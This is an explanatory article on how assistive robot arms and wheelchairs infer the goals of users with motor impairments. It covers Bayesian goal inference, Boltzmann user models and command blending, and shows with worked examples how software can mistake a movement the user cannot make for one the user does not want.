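# Intent inference for users with motor impairments in assistive robotics

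## What must an assistive robot guess about its user?

Assistive robots help people with motor impairments move around and handle objects. The most common is the powered wheelchair. A newer kind is a robot arm mounted on a wheelchair, such as Kinova's JACO, which lets someone who cannot lift a hand pick up a glass. Users control both with a joystick, head switches or a breath-operated straw. These devices transmit much less information than a robot arm needs, and the user's body may distort some of it. Intent inference means working out what the user wants from these limited and unreliable commands, so that software can supply the rest of the control. A recurring mistake is to treat a movement the user cannot make as one the user does not want.

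### The interfaces

A two-axis joystick registers tilt forwards and backwards and to either side, and a three-axis joystick also registers twist. Both are proportional, meaning that a bigger push gives a faster movement. Someone who cannot use their hands needs a different device. In a head array, pads in the headrest detect the head at the back, left and right, and each pad is either on or off. With sip-and-puff, the user sucks or blows on a straw while a sensor measures the pressure. The sensor gives a continuous reading, but clinical set-ups usually divide it into four commands: hard sip, soft sip, soft puff and hard puff.

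Clinicians choose an interface to suit the person, and some people cannot use certain devices. In *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation*, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020) tested three interfaces, including a joystick and a head array, with eight people who had spinal cord injuries. One participant had no control of the upper limbs and could not use the joystick, and another wore a neck brace and could not use the head array. *Controlling a robotic arm for functional tasks using a wireless head-joystick*, a case study of a child born without arms or legs, notes that voice and gaze control can interfere with ordinary talking and looking.

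### Degrees of freedom and control modes

A degree of freedom is one independent way a robot can move. A wheelchair driver can control both speed and heading at once with a two-axis joystick. Placing a gripper in any position and orientation takes six degrees of freedom, three for position (forward and back, left and right, up and down) and three for rotation. Opening and closing the gripper adds a seventh.

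No common interface can command all seven movements at once, so engineers divide them into control modes. A mode is the subset of movements that the interface can command at one time, and the user switches modes to reach the others. Barsoum, Nejati Javaremi and colleagues (2026) give a typical division in *Interface-Aware Trajectory Reconstruction of Limited Demonstrations for Robot Learning*. The arm needs seven modes with sip-and-puff, which commands one movement at a time, and four with a two-axis joystick. Three of the joystick modes control two movements each, and the fourth controls only the gripper. Nejati Javaremi and Argall count six modes for a one-dimensional interface because they leave out the gripper. Mode switching is still the standard way to control these arms, according to *Point and Go* (2025), which proposes a replacement for the usual pair of translation and rotation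 modes.

Fetching a cup shows how much work this takes. Suppose the seven sip-and-puff modes form a loop: forward–back, left–right, up–down, the three rotations, and gripper. Soft sips and puffs move the arm. A hard puff switches to the next mode, and a hard sip returns to the previous one. The arm starts in the forward–back mode.

One hard puff switches to left–right, and the user lines the gripper up with the cup. Another switches to up–down, and the user lowers the gripper to the right height. Two hard sips return to forward–back for the approach, and one more wraps around the loop to gripper mode, where the user closes the fingers. Three hard puffs return to up–down, and the user lifts the cup. Two hard sips then switch to forward–back to bring the cup towards the user, two hard puffs switch to up–down to lower it, and three hard sips switch to gripper mode to release it. The task takes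 eight movements and fifteen switching commands if every breath comes out as the user intended. Setting the cup upside down, as on a dish rack, would add a rotation and at least two more switching commands. On a two-axis joystick whose four modes also form a loop, the original task takes nine switching commands.

Other layouts burden the user differently. *Intuitive sequence matching algorithm applied to a sip-and-puff control interface* (2020) describes the more common commercial version of sip-and-puff, in which the modes scroll past on a screen and the user exhales when the right one lights up, so part of the burden is waiting.

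Counts from real trials are of a similar size. Tao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *LAMS*, had ten people in their early twenties operate an arm with the two-axis thumbstick of a game controller. With ordinary grouped modes, their published percentages imply about 13 manual switches to uncap a bottle, pick it up and pour from it, and about 9 to put a book on a shelf. Those figures come from the third attempt at each task. (Their own system, which switches modes automatically, brought both below four.)

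In *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching* (2016), Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa measured how much time people spend switching a robot arm's control modes. Six able-bodied people used a three-axis joystick and a Kinova arm to dial 911, pour water and unscrew a jar. They spent 17.4% of the task time changing modes, averaging more than 100 switches over about half an hour without getting noticeably faster at it. The researchers also interviewed three people who used a JACO arm at home every day. These users reported that elementary tasks such as eating took so many movements that they often gave up and left the task to a caregiver. They also found it hard to remember which mode the arm was in, a problem Kinova employees conceded could be "a real nightmare".

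Losing track of the current mode leads to a mode error, which *In-home and remote use of robotic body surrogates* (2018) defines as the correct command given in the wrong mode. For example, the user blows softly to bring the cup closer, but the arm swings it sideways. Software that uses only the arm's motion cannot distinguish this accident from an intended movement.

### How the body alters the input

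*Turning Assistive Machines into Assistive Robots* (Argall, 2015) calls it a paradox that people with more severe motor impairments often find it harder to operate the machines that might help them. Part of the reason is the number of modes, as calculated above. People with severe paralysis cannot use a joystick and are left with interfaces that command one movement at a time, so they have the most modes to switch between. They also have the least reliable means of switching. Argall describes their signals as limited in bandwidth, duration and strength.

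Damage to the spinal cord usually brings weakness, loss of movement and coordination, and altered reflexes below the level of the injury, as *Cursor control by Kalman filter with a non-invasive body–machine interface* summarises it. Each sort of impairment should leave its own mark on the input:

- Weakness makes an action fall short. The joystick registers a slow command where the user meant a fast one, or the straw registers a soft puff in place of a hard one.
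- A limited range of motion removes commands entirely. A wrist that does not bend to the right cannot push a stick to the right, however much its owner wants to go there.
- Spasticity, the involuntary tightening of muscles after damage to the brain or spinal cord, can hold a stick over after the user has decided to stop, or press a switch that the user never meant to touch.
- Tremor, a rhythmic shaking, adds a back-and-forth wobble to a joystick signal and may turn one press of a switch into several.

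Fatigue makes all of these worse as the day goes on, and by evening a user may be unable to give a command they could give in the morning. A user may also accept a less precise interface because it is less tiring.

Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, point out that sip-and-puff users must control both movement and mode switching with their breath, which is hard to regulate, and that stress, tiredness and saliva in the straw interfere. In their study, ten participants steered a simulated robot along routes that could be completed with five mode switches. Without assistance, they made up to three times that many, even on runs that reached the target in time.

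Some of this distortion is not caused by disability. Barsoum, Zhang and colleagues, in *Curating User-Defined Interface Maps For Robot Teleoperation*, asked ten people without motor impairments to issue the commands they thought suited various robot motions, and classified the errors. A signal might go in the wrong direction, spill into a second channel, fail to appear, drop out for a moment, or start late and stop early. Engineers can use these categories to describe errors, but the error rates of unimpaired volunteers are a poor guide to those of someone with a tremor.

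### Four levels of intent

What the robot's software ought to infer depends on where the uncertainty lies. Researchers work at four levels, which the cup example separates.

| Level | In the cup example | Methods that work there |
|---|---|---|
| Interface-level action: what the user physically does to the device | A soft puff, though the sensor registered a hard one | Input distortion models, which give the probability of each measured input for each input the user meant |
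| Task-level action: what that input makes the robot do | Move the gripper forward, as opposed to switching mode | Interface-aware correction, which blocks or replaces commands that look unintended |
| Goal: the outcome the user is after | This cup and not the glass beside it | Goal inference in shared autonomy |
| Reward function: a numerical description of what the user values in how the task is done | Keep the cup upright and away from the face | Learning from the user's demonstrations and corrections |

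Gopinath and colleagues distinguish the interface level from the task level because a wrong command has two possible causes. The user may remember correctly that a soft puff moves the arm but blow too hard, or may misremember the code and produce a hard puff as intended. A model of the user's breathing will detect the first error but not the second. Detecting the second requires an estimate of how well the user has learned the code, and more training may be a better way to correct it.

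Two people with the same goal can have different reward functions. Both may want the same cup but differ over whether the arm should pass close to a laptop on the way. A preference can also hold across goals, as when someone always wants hot drinks kept upright, whichever mug is on the table. An estimate of the reward function can therefore carry over from one task to the next, unlike an estimate of the current goal. The trajectory reconstruction of Barsoum and colleagues falls between the levels. It uses a recorded series of task-level actions to rebuild the motion that the demonstrator would presumably have made through a less restrictive interface.

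An error low in the table leads to errors in the rows above it. If the software treats an accidental mode switch as deliberate, it infers a task-level action the user did not intend, and it may then take the sideways swing that follows as evidence that the user wants the glass.

### Shared autonomy and Bayes' rule

Inference matters because the robot acts on it. In shared autonomy, the user and the robot's software jointly determine the robot's motion. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, describe several ways to divide control. The software may take over at fixed points in a task. It may control some degrees of freedom, such as the angle of the gripper, while the user controls the rest. Or it may continuously blend its own command with the user's, often giving its own more weight as it becomes more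 confident about what the user wants. If the software is confident in a wrong guess, this blending gives more weight to a command that moves the arm in a direction the user did not choose.

Many of these systems compute their confidence with Bayes' rule, which revises beliefs in light of evidence. The system multiplies how plausible each explanation was beforehand by how likely the observed evidence would be if that explanation were true. The explanation with the larger product is more plausible, and the ratio of the products is how many times more plausible it is.

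The same sensor reading can support opposite conclusions about two users, which is why Gopinath and colleagues estimate error rates separately for each user. In an invented example, the gripper is halfway to the cup when the sensor registers a hard puff, which would switch the mode. Given the situation, there was a 90% chance that the user meant to keep moving with a soft puff and a 10% chance that the user meant to switch. If this user's soft puffs register as hard 20% of the time and hard puffs register as hard 90% of the time, multiplying the probabilities gives 0.18 for an intended soft puff and 0.09 for an intended hard one, so the odds are two to one that the user did not mean to switch. If soft puffs register as hard only 2% of the time, the first product falls to 0.018, and the odds are five to one that the user meant to switch.

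The rule can separate two explanations only if they predict different evidence, and a restrictive interface tends to make them predict the same evidence. In another of their experiments, Herlant and colleagues had volunteers steer a simulated robot to a target, with a shortcut through a tunnel that required frequent mode switches. When switching was instant, nearly everyone took the tunnel. When each switch took a second, some went the long way round, and an observer who saw only their routes might have concluded that they disliked tunnels. The reconstruction method of Barsoum and colleagues can make the opposite mistake. If a sip-and-puff user moves along one axis and then another, the algorithm attributes the sequence to the device and merges the two movements into a diagonal. Barsoum and colleagues acknowledge that it would do the same to a user who wanted the movements in that order.

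A movement that the user never makes is even harder to interpret. Suppose someone uses a breath-controlled robotic arm to fetch cups for a month and never tilts its wrist. The user may dislike tilting because it spills the drink. Alternatively, switching to the tilting mode may take too many breaths, or a hard puff that this user cannot produce. The log contains no tilting in either case, so even a longer log of the same kind would not help the robot tell whether the user dislikes tilting or cannot command it.

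## How do shared-autonomy systems infer a user's goal?

A shared-autonomy system can infer a user's goal from the commands the user is already giving to steer the robot arm. Some systems ask the user to name the goal instead, but most researchers avoid this. Jain and Argall (2018), in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, argue that announcing every goal adds to the user's mental load. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), whose software infers goals from steering commands, point out in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* that some goals, such as where to put a cup down or how large a bite to cut, vary continuously, so a menu cannot list them all.

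### Updating a belief after each input

The software starts with a list of candidate goals, usually the objects on the table. It gives each a prior probability, and if it knows nothing of the user's habits it treats them all as equally likely. It also needs a user model, which gives the probability of every possible input from someone who wants a particular goal. After every input, the software applies Bayes' rule to each goal and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

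b′(g) = P(u | x, g) × b(g) ÷ [sum over all goals h of P(u | x, h) × b(h)]

Here u is the input, x is the arm's current position, and b(g) and b′(g) are the probabilities of goal g before and after the input. Researchers call the set of probabilities over all goals the belief.

Most of the difficulty lies in the user model. The usual choice is the Boltzmann model:

P(u | x, g) = exp(β × Q(x, u, g)) ÷ [sum over all available inputs v of exp(β × Q(x, v, g))]

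Q(x, u, g) is the value of input u to a user who wants goal g when the arm is at x, for instance how much closer u brings the gripper to g. The denominator sums over the choice set, which is every input the software assumes the user could have given. β measures how reliably the user picks the best input. At β = 0, all inputs are equally likely whatever the goal, so they give no information about it. At very high β, the model assigns almost no probability to any input except the best one.

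In an invented example, a cup stands ahead of the gripper and to the left, and a glass stands equally far ahead and to the right. The user can push a stick forwards, back, left or right. A forward push brings the gripper 0.8 units closer to both objects. A left push brings it 0.6 units closer to the cup and takes it 0.6 units further from the glass. With β at 2, someone who wants the cup pushes forwards 56% of the time, left 38%, right 3% and back 2%. For someone who wants the glass, the left and right figures are swapped. A forward push is therefore no evidence for either object. Someone who wants the cup is eleven times as likely to push left as someone who wants the glass, so a left push raises the probability that the user wants the cup from 50% to 92%. With β at 0.5, the same push raises it only to 65%.

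Javdani and colleagues work with costs instead of values, following a method that Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. The probability of an input is exp(V − Q). Q is now the expected cost of giving that input and then continuing to the goal, and V makes the probabilities sum to one, since exp(−V) is the sum of exp(−Q) over all inputs. Because joystick inputs and arm positions are continuous, calculating V exactly would take too long. Javdani and colleagues replace it with the cost of the best route to the goal, an approximation they take from Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa. Q − V is then the extra cost of an input compared with the best route. A push straight at the cup adds no extra cost, and the probability of any other push falls exponentially with the extra cost it adds.

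Many systems simplify further and look only at where the arm started and where it is now. Suppose a cup and a glass were both 50 cm from the gripper at the start. The gripper has travelled 20 cm and is now 32 cm from the cup and 45 cm from the glass. This route is 2 cm longer than the direct path to the cup but 15 cm longer than the direct path to the glass, so the cup becomes more likely. Javdani and colleagues warn that this shortcut goes wrong once the robot starts to help. The arm's position then reflects the robot's assistance as well as the user's commands, so the software would count movement it had caused as evidence for its own guess. Their system updates the belief from the user's inputs alone.

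### Blending the user's command with the robot's

Dragan and Srinivasa's policy blending, which they set out in 2013, became one of the most common ways to act on a belief. The software picks the most likely goal, works out the command that would take the arm there, and mixes it with the user's:

blended command = (1 − α) × user's command + α × robot's command

The blending weight α lies between 0 and 1 and normally grows with the software's confidence. Dragan and Srinivasa showed that several older schemes are special cases of this blending. In a full takeover, for example, α jumps from 0 to 1 when confidence passes a threshold.

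Confidence can be measured very simply. According to Javdani and colleagues, Dragan and Srinivasa's experiments used 1 − d/D, where d is the distance from the gripper to the nearest target and D is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. If D is one metre, a gripper 25 cm from the cup gives a confidence of 0.75, whatever the user is doing with the joystick. Jain and Argall instead subtract the probability of the second most likely goal from that of the most likely one, so the push to the left in the example above gives a confidence of 84 percentage points. Their robot does not assist below 30 points. Above that, its share of the command grows with confidence, up to 70%.

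Blending has two known weaknesses. First, the average of two good commands can be a bad command. If the user steers left around a vase and the software steers right, the blended command may send the arm into the vase. Second, the software is slow to help because it must single out one goal before it can assist. When Javdani and colleagues had people spear food with a robot arm, the blending system took an average of 29.4 seconds to first reach its confidence threshold, and it assisted only 31% of the time.

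### Helping towards several goals at once

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) proposed a way to avoid the delay, and Javdani and colleagues tested it further in the 2017 paper. The method treats the user's goal as a hidden variable in a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model of how to act when part of the situation is unknown. The robot looks for the movement with the lowest expected cost across all the possible goals, weighted by how likely each one is, so it never has to settle on one goal.

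An exact solution is out of reach for a real arm. Hindsight optimization approximates it by calculating the cost of a movement separately for each goal, as if that goal were certain, and then averaging:

Q(b, u, a) = sum over all goals g of b(g) × Q(x, u, a, g)

Here a is the robot's movement and u is the user's command. The robot chooses the a with the lowest total. With the belief split evenly between the cup and the glass, moving forwards lowers the cost for both, so the robot moves forwards. A blending system that measured confidence by the gap between the two goals' probabilities would have a confidence of zero and give no help. Once the gripper is level with the two objects and between them, no movement helps with both, so the hindsight system also has to wait for the user.

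The averaging treats uncertainty about the goal as though it will disappear at the next moment, so the robot never moves just to make the user's next command more revealing. Javdani and colleagues consider this acceptable because a user steers continuously and so supplies information without being prompted. That is a fair assumption for someone holding a joystick but a weaker one for someone who can manage only an occasional puff. The method also assumes that the user never changes goal and chooses inputs without considering the robot's help.

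Two experiments compared hindsight optimization with blending. In the simpler task, ten people with experience in robotics used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were faster with hindsight optimization (p = 0.006) and moved the joysticks less (p = 0.021), but felt more in control with blending. In the harder task, 23 able-bodied people used a two-axis joystick with three control modes to position a fork above one of three bites of food. The arm was Kinova's MICO, which is sold as an assistive device. Participants speared their chosen bite more often with hindsight optimization than with direct control (p = 0.021) or blending (p = 0.0498, barely under the usual 0.05 threshold). They were also faster and used the joystick less than with blending.

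These comparisons don't isolate the effect of helping towards several goals. The blending system used the distance-based measure of confidence, which doesn't use joystick input, whereas the hindsight system updated its belief from every input. With a better estimate of the goal, the blending system would have started helping sooner and might have closed some of the gap.

### When the user changes goal

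People change their minds, and a belief that has built up over many inputs is slow to follow. Jain and Argall allow for this with a probability Δ that the user switches goal between one update and the next. Each update then has two steps:

b′(g) ∝ P(o | g) × [sum over all goals h of P(g | h) × b(h)]

The sum spreads some probability from every goal to the others. P(g | h) is 1 − Δ if g and h are the same goal, and otherwise Δ divided by the number of remaining goals. Jain and Argall set Δ to 0.1. The software then multiplies the sum by the probability of the new observation o and rescales the results to add up to one, as the sign ∝ indicates.

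Δ has a large effect. Suppose the belief stands at 99% for the cup when the user decides on the glass and pushes right, an input eleven times as likely from someone who wants the glass as from someone who wants the cup. That push raises the belief in the glass to only 10% if Δ is zero, but to 57% if Δ is 0.1. However, with Δ at 0.1, a belief of 99% also falls to 55% after ten updates without new evidence, so a user who stops to rest could lose much of what their earlier commands had established.

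Jain and Argall's full system also uses the arm's position as evidence, which slows this loss in practice. It multiplies the Boltzmann probability of the user's command by a term that falls exponentially with the distance between gripper and goal. Other evidence, such as gaze, could be included in the same way. Multiplying treats the sources as independent once the goal is known, which is only roughly true here, since pushing towards the cup also brings the gripper closer to it.

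To gauge how hard it is to infer a goal, Jain and Argall first tested people. Twelve able-bodied novices aged 19 to 35 watched a MICO arm replay 30 recorded movements towards one of two to four objects, and named the object they thought it was heading for. An expert had recorded the movements with a three-axis joystick, switching targets partway through eight of them. The observers were seldom wrong but often unsure. The full system was both correct and confident more of the time than they were.

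The same twelve people then steered the arm themselves through four tasks of fetching, pouring and placing, while four inference methods ran side by side. The method that used only the current distance to each object recognised the goal much later than the others (p < 0.001). The method that compared the route so far with the best route identified a goal fastest, but it often gave high confidence to the wrong goal after the user changed their mind. On those trials the full system had a significantly better log-loss (p < 0.01), a score that penalises confident errors most heavily. The two methods did not differ significantly in the proportion of time they were right.

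Participants completed the tasks faster with the full system than with unassisted control (p < 0.001) and switched modes less. They were also faster with the full system than with assistance based on distance alone (p < 0.05). According to the published protocol, however, they did every task first without help, then with the distance-based version, and then with the full system, so some of the improvement may be due to practice.

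Jain and Argall fitted a single β for all users from a pilot experiment, and planned to fit one for each user. They did so in their follow-up, *Probabilistic Human Intent Recognition for Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (2019). This method did better than existing ones in many scenarios and about as well in the rest, and the limits of the interface affected its performance. Jain's doctoral dissertation, *Mathematical Models for Human-Robot Systems in Assistive Robotics* (2019), reports joystick and sip-and-puff experiments that included people with motor impairments, and compares each person's own β with values fitted to other participants.

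### Systems that find the goals themselves

All of these methods need a correct list of goals. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (Belsare, Karimi, et al., 2025) tested what happens when the list is wrong. The researchers placed a target object behind and between two others and gave the software only the positions of those two. Whenever the user steered towards the target, the software pulled the arm towards one of the other two objects. One participant thought the robot was stuck in an infinite loop. People could complete the task only because the researchers had capped the robot's share of the command at 80%. They did significantly better with no assistance.

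Belsare and colleagues' alternative, VOSA (vision-only shared autonomy), builds the list from a depth camera on the robot's wrist. It discards the table and background from the image, uses an off-the-shelf object detector to count the objects, and groups the remaining points into that many clusters. The centre of each cluster becomes a candidate goal. The software then scores each goal from the current moment alone:

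confidence = 0.3 × (agreement between the user's command and a step straight towards the goal) + 0.7 × exp(−distance to the goal)

This method uses no prior and no memory of earlier inputs, so it isn't Bayesian inference. The goal with the highest score sets the blending weight. If the user gives no command, the agreement term is zero and the nearest object scores highest. Belsare and colleagues present this as a convenience, since a user can hand over control by letting go of the stick. But a user who pauses to rest, or whose puff fails to register, would hand over control unintentionally.

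Eighteen people recruited on a university campus, with an average age of 25, tested VOSA by using a game controller to operate a seven-jointed Kinova arm. They placed two objects on pedestals faster with VOSA than without assistance (p = 0.03), and their times were within 10.5%, or about eight seconds, of those with a system that was given the objects' locations. With the hidden target, participants needed less time and effort with VOSA than with the system that had the incomplete list (p < 0.001). On a third task, in which a colleague kept unloading bottles for the arm to shelve, the two systems did not differ significantly in time or effort. The researchers gave VOSA the places where objects could go, and it depends on the detector counting the objects correctly.

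GUIDER (2025), designed for a wheeled robot with an arm, also works without a list of goals. It separately estimates where the operator is driving and which object the operator wants to grasp. For driving, it combines the operator's velocity commands with a map of free and occupied space. For grasping, it uses which objects stand out in the camera image, which of them the gripper could hold, and how the gripper is moving. Its evaluation was a small study in simulation.

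Casper (2025) uses a vision-language model, an AI model trained on images and text, to infer the user's likely goal from a short stretch of their steering and the camera view. The robot then carries out the matching skill from a library. The model supplies a common-sense prior that a list of positions cannot. For example, someone who has just picked up a mug next to a coffee machine probably wants coffee. Casper's evaluation reported better task performance and lower mental load than direct control or earlier forms of assistance.

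### Learning how much to help

Designers usually choose the thresholds in a blending system. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with a neural network. Its system, BRACE, keeps a Bayesian belief over a list of goals, much as older systems do. The network receives the whole belief and information about nearby obstacles, and outputs the blending weight. During training, the success or failure of the assistance also adjusts the inference, making the belief more useful for deciding when to help.

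The user model is a Boltzmann model that uses a cost instead of a value. The cost is 0.7 times the angle between the user's command and the direction of the goal, plus 0.3 times the difference between the command's strength and the ideal strength. Farhadi and colleagues fitted β to 1,968 recorded cursor movements and got 10. This can't be compared with Jain and Argall's 0.045, because β depends on the units each system uses to measure value. On 194 held-out movements, the fitted model identified the right goal 74.6% of the time a quarter of the way along the path and 91.2% of the time at the halfway point.

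Farhadi and colleagues also prove, under assumptions about how the benefit of assistance varies, that the best blending weight falls as the goal becomes less certain and rises as obstacles tighten. This seems to contradict hindsight optimization, which helps even when every goal is equally likely. The two results answer different questions. The proof concerns how much weight the robot's command should get, whereas hindsight optimization chooses the command itself and can often find one that suits several goals. A second theorem gives the expected loss from using one blending weight when each goal has its own ideal weight:

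expected loss = ½ × average over goals of [curvature × (ideal weight for that goal − weight used)²]

The curvature measures how sharply the benefit drops as the weight moves away from its ideal value. If every goal requires the same amount of help, the loss is zero and knowing the full belief is no better than having a single best guess.

Twelve people tested BRACE by using a game controller to steer a cursor past obstacles to a target. They reached the target in 98.3% of trials with BRACE, 72.1% without help, and 92.5% with IDA, a recent method that steps in only when it rates the robot's action above the user's. Trials took an average of 3.3 seconds with BRACE, 8.4 without help, and 5.1 with IDA. The weight BRACE gave the robot's command averaged 0.28 at the start of a movement and rose to 0.74 as the goal became clear. In a separate ablation, a version whose inference module stayed fixed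 during training succeeded 81.5% of the time, compared with 94.9% for the best jointly trained version, which supports training the inference module with the rest of the system.

The evidence for robot arms is more limited because both arm experiments were run in simulation with a simulated user. The simulated user's unsteadiness came from recordings of 23 people aged 19 to 34 moving a cursor with brain signals. In the more realistic experiment, placing a cube in one of three similar bins, BRACE succeeded in 86% of trials and IDA in 68%. Farhadi and colleagues had screened the twelve cursor participants for neurological disease that might affect their movement.

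### Where each method assumes what the user can do

Each of these methods relies on some assumption about the user's capability rather than measuring it directly, and the assumption enters at a different point in each.

| Method | Where it assumes what the user can do |
|---|---|
| Blending with distance-based confidence | In the confidence measure: the user must be able to bring the arm near the goal before help arrives |
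| Hindsight optimization (Javdani and colleagues) | In the choice set, which covers all inputs, and in the value function, which counts distance but not mode switches or physical effort |
| Recursive Bayesian inference (Jain and Argall) | In the value function, which compares the user's command with the one the robot would give, and in β |
| VOSA (Belsare and colleagues) | In the agreement term, which expects commands that point straight at the goal |
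| GUIDER | In its reading of the operator's velocity commands; its tests of what can be grasped concern the gripper |
| Casper | In the commonsense prior, which reflects what people in general tend to do |
| BRACE (Farhadi and colleagues) | In the training data, and in the ideal strength of a command |

Jain and Argall expect β to account for impairment, awkward interfaces and distractions. Lowering β makes the software more cautious, but it also weakens the evidence from every input. For someone who steers forwards precisely but cannot push left at all, the model would need to remove the left push from the choice set, and so from the denominator. Lowering β would instead weaken the reliable evidence from their forward pushes and still treat the left push as possible.

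BRACE shows how an assumption of this kind can favour one goal over another. In its model, the ideal command gets weaker as the cursor nears the goal, because people slow down when they are close. Suppose two targets lie in the same direction, and the ideal command is a full push for the far one and a half push for the near one. If a user wants the far target but their weak hand can manage only a half push, that push exactly matches the ideal for the near target. For the far target, the penalty is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, which β multiplies to 1.5. Ignoring the denominators, the push would come out as about four and a half times more likely if the user wanted the near target, and each further half push would strengthen the error.

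## How does "cannot" get read as "does not want"?

The mistake comes from the denominator of the Boltzmann model, which sums over every input in the choice set. An input counts against a goal when the choice set contains another that would have served the goal better. If the choice set includes an input the user's body cannot produce, the software treats it as an option the user rejected.

Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, define a user's choice set as everything that person can show the robot. They point out that existing methods often fill this set with every motion the arm can make, but someone with a weak wrist and a two-axis joystick can produce only some of those motions.

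The same error can happen with people who have no impairment. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught their eye and they never noticed the cheaper, fuller packet nearby. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they prefer flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

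### A cup, a book and five idle steps

Take a user who can push a joystick to the left but not to the right. A cup stands on the left and a book on the right, and the user may also want neither. At each step the user can push left, push right or leave the stick alone, and each input has a value that depends on what they want:

| What the user wants | Push left | Idle | Push right |
|---|---|---|---|
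| Cup | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Book | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Nothing | 0 | +1 | 0 |

The three possibilities start out equally likely, and β is 1. The user wants the book but cannot push right, so the joystick registers five idle steps in a row.

Suppose the software assumes that all three inputs are possible. Since exp(1) is 2.718, exp(0) is 1 and exp(−1) is 0.368, the probability of a single idle step is:

- for someone who wants the cup, 1 ÷ (2.718 + 1 + 0.368) = 0.245
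- for someone who wants the book, 1 ÷ (0.368 + 1 + 2.718) = 0.245
- for someone who wants nothing, 2.718 ÷ (1 + 2.718 + 1) = 0.576

Raising these to the fifth power gives 0.00088 for the cup, 0.00088 for the book and 0.0635 for "nothing", which add up to 0.0652. Dividing each by the total gives 97% for "nothing" and about 1% each for the cup and the book.

Now suppose the software knows that this user cannot push right. The right push disappears from all three denominators:

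- for someone who wants the cup, 1 ÷ (2.718 + 1) = 0.269
- for someone who wants the book, 1 ÷ (0.368 + 1) = 0.731
- for someone who wants nothing, 2.718 ÷ (1 + 2.718) = 0.731

The fifth powers are 0.0014, 0.2088 and 0.2088, which sum to 0.4190. "Book" and "nothing" each get 49.8%, and the cup gets 0.3%.

The first calculation assumes that a user who wants the book will push right two-thirds of the time, so every idle step counts as evidence that they don't want it. After one idle step, the probability of "nothing" is only 54%, but each further idle step multiplies the odds of "nothing" against the book by 2.35, so the longer the user waits for help, the less likely the software considers it that they want the book.

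Accounting for what the user can do removes that false certainty while keeping the real evidence. The cup's probability still drops to 0.3%, because the user could have pushed left at any time and did not. But the book and "nothing" remain equally likely, even after five hundred idle steps, because both predict the same behaviour from this user. Telling them apart requires another kind of evidence, such as an answer to a question.

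The exact tie depends on the values in the table. If a push away from the book had a value of −0.5 instead of −1, "nothing" would lead the book 69% to 31% after the same five steps. That lead would come from the designer's choice of value, since the user's behavior would be the same.

### Treating inability as noise

A designer who doesn't know what a user can do might lower β instead, in line with Jain and Argall's view that β can account for impairment. With β at 0.2 and all three inputs still in the choice set, an idle step has a probability of 0.329 for someone who wants the cup or the book and 0.379 for someone who wants nothing. After five idle steps, the probability is 50% for "nothing" and 25% each for the cup and the book.

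This looks better than 97%, but the cup is now as likely as the book, because the low β has discarded the evidence against the cup along with the false evidence against the book. The low β also only delays the error. "Nothing" is back at 97% after thirty idle steps, or three seconds in a system that updates ten times a second.

Changing β does even less when the software estimates the values themselves instead of choosing from a fixed list. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) proved that when a reward function is inferred from behaviour, a Boltzmann model with the wrong β still correctly ranks all ways of behaving, given unlimited data, because the wrong β only rescales the values. By the same reasoning, if the model is wrong because an input is missing, adjusting β rescales the mistaken values without changing their order.

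The guarantee covers no other kind of error. Skalse and Abate also proved that the standard models lose it when they are wrong about what actions do. If a user's push never moves the stick, software that assumes it will can be described as making this error. Skalse and Abate note that a nearly correct description of what actions do would presumably give nearly correct preferences, but software that assumes a user can move in a whole direction they can't is far from nearly correct.

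The Boltzmann model gives every action a nonzero probability, so Skalse and Abate suggest in passing that most sensible algorithms would treat an action a person never takes as possible but rare. That assumption is wrong for a user who cannot push right. With β at 1, an algorithm that assumes an input is a thousand times rarer than idling will infer that the user values that input 6.9 points less than idling, even if the user is unable to make it.

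*Human irrationality* (2021) compared robots that had the correct model of a simulated person's irrationality with robots that always assumed a Boltzmann model. Using the wrong model harmed the inference far more than the irrationality itself did. One simulated person was short-sighted and could see only the nearer of two rewards. When this person takes the nearer reward, a Boltzmann robot infers that the farther one cannot be much better. In effect, the farther reward was never an option for this person, just as the right push was never an option for the joystick user.

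Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that very mild errors in the model of the person can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also constructed small biases with arbitrarily large effects, but they identified reasonable assumptions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. That bound still allows a large error in the reward here, because the error in the model is large. For someone who wants the book, the software expects a right push 67% of the time, but the true figure is zero.

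### Impossible, distorted and costly inputs

So far, the user has been unable to make the right push. Bodies and interfaces also limit people in other ways, and each kind of limit belongs in a different part of the model.

The user never produces an impossible input, so the software should remove it from the choice set. A distorted input is one the device records as something other than what the user intended. Farhadi and colleagues give the example of a person whose neck movements consistently overshoot the target. The software should keep this kind of input in the choice set and add an input distortion model. A painful or tiring input reaches the device correctly. It also stays in the choice set, with a penalty for the pain or fatigue subtracted from its value.

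The same five idle readings lead to very different beliefs depending on which of these the software assumes:

| Assumption about the right push | Cup | Book | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, and always registers | 1.3% | 1.3% | 97.3% |
| Impossible | 0.3% | 49.8% | 49.8% |
| Registers as idle four times out of five | 0.6% | 54.8% | 44.6% |
| Registers, but costs the user 1 point of effort | 0.8% | 9.3% | 89.9% |
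| Registers, but costs the user 3 points of effort | 0.4% | 39.8% | 59.7% |

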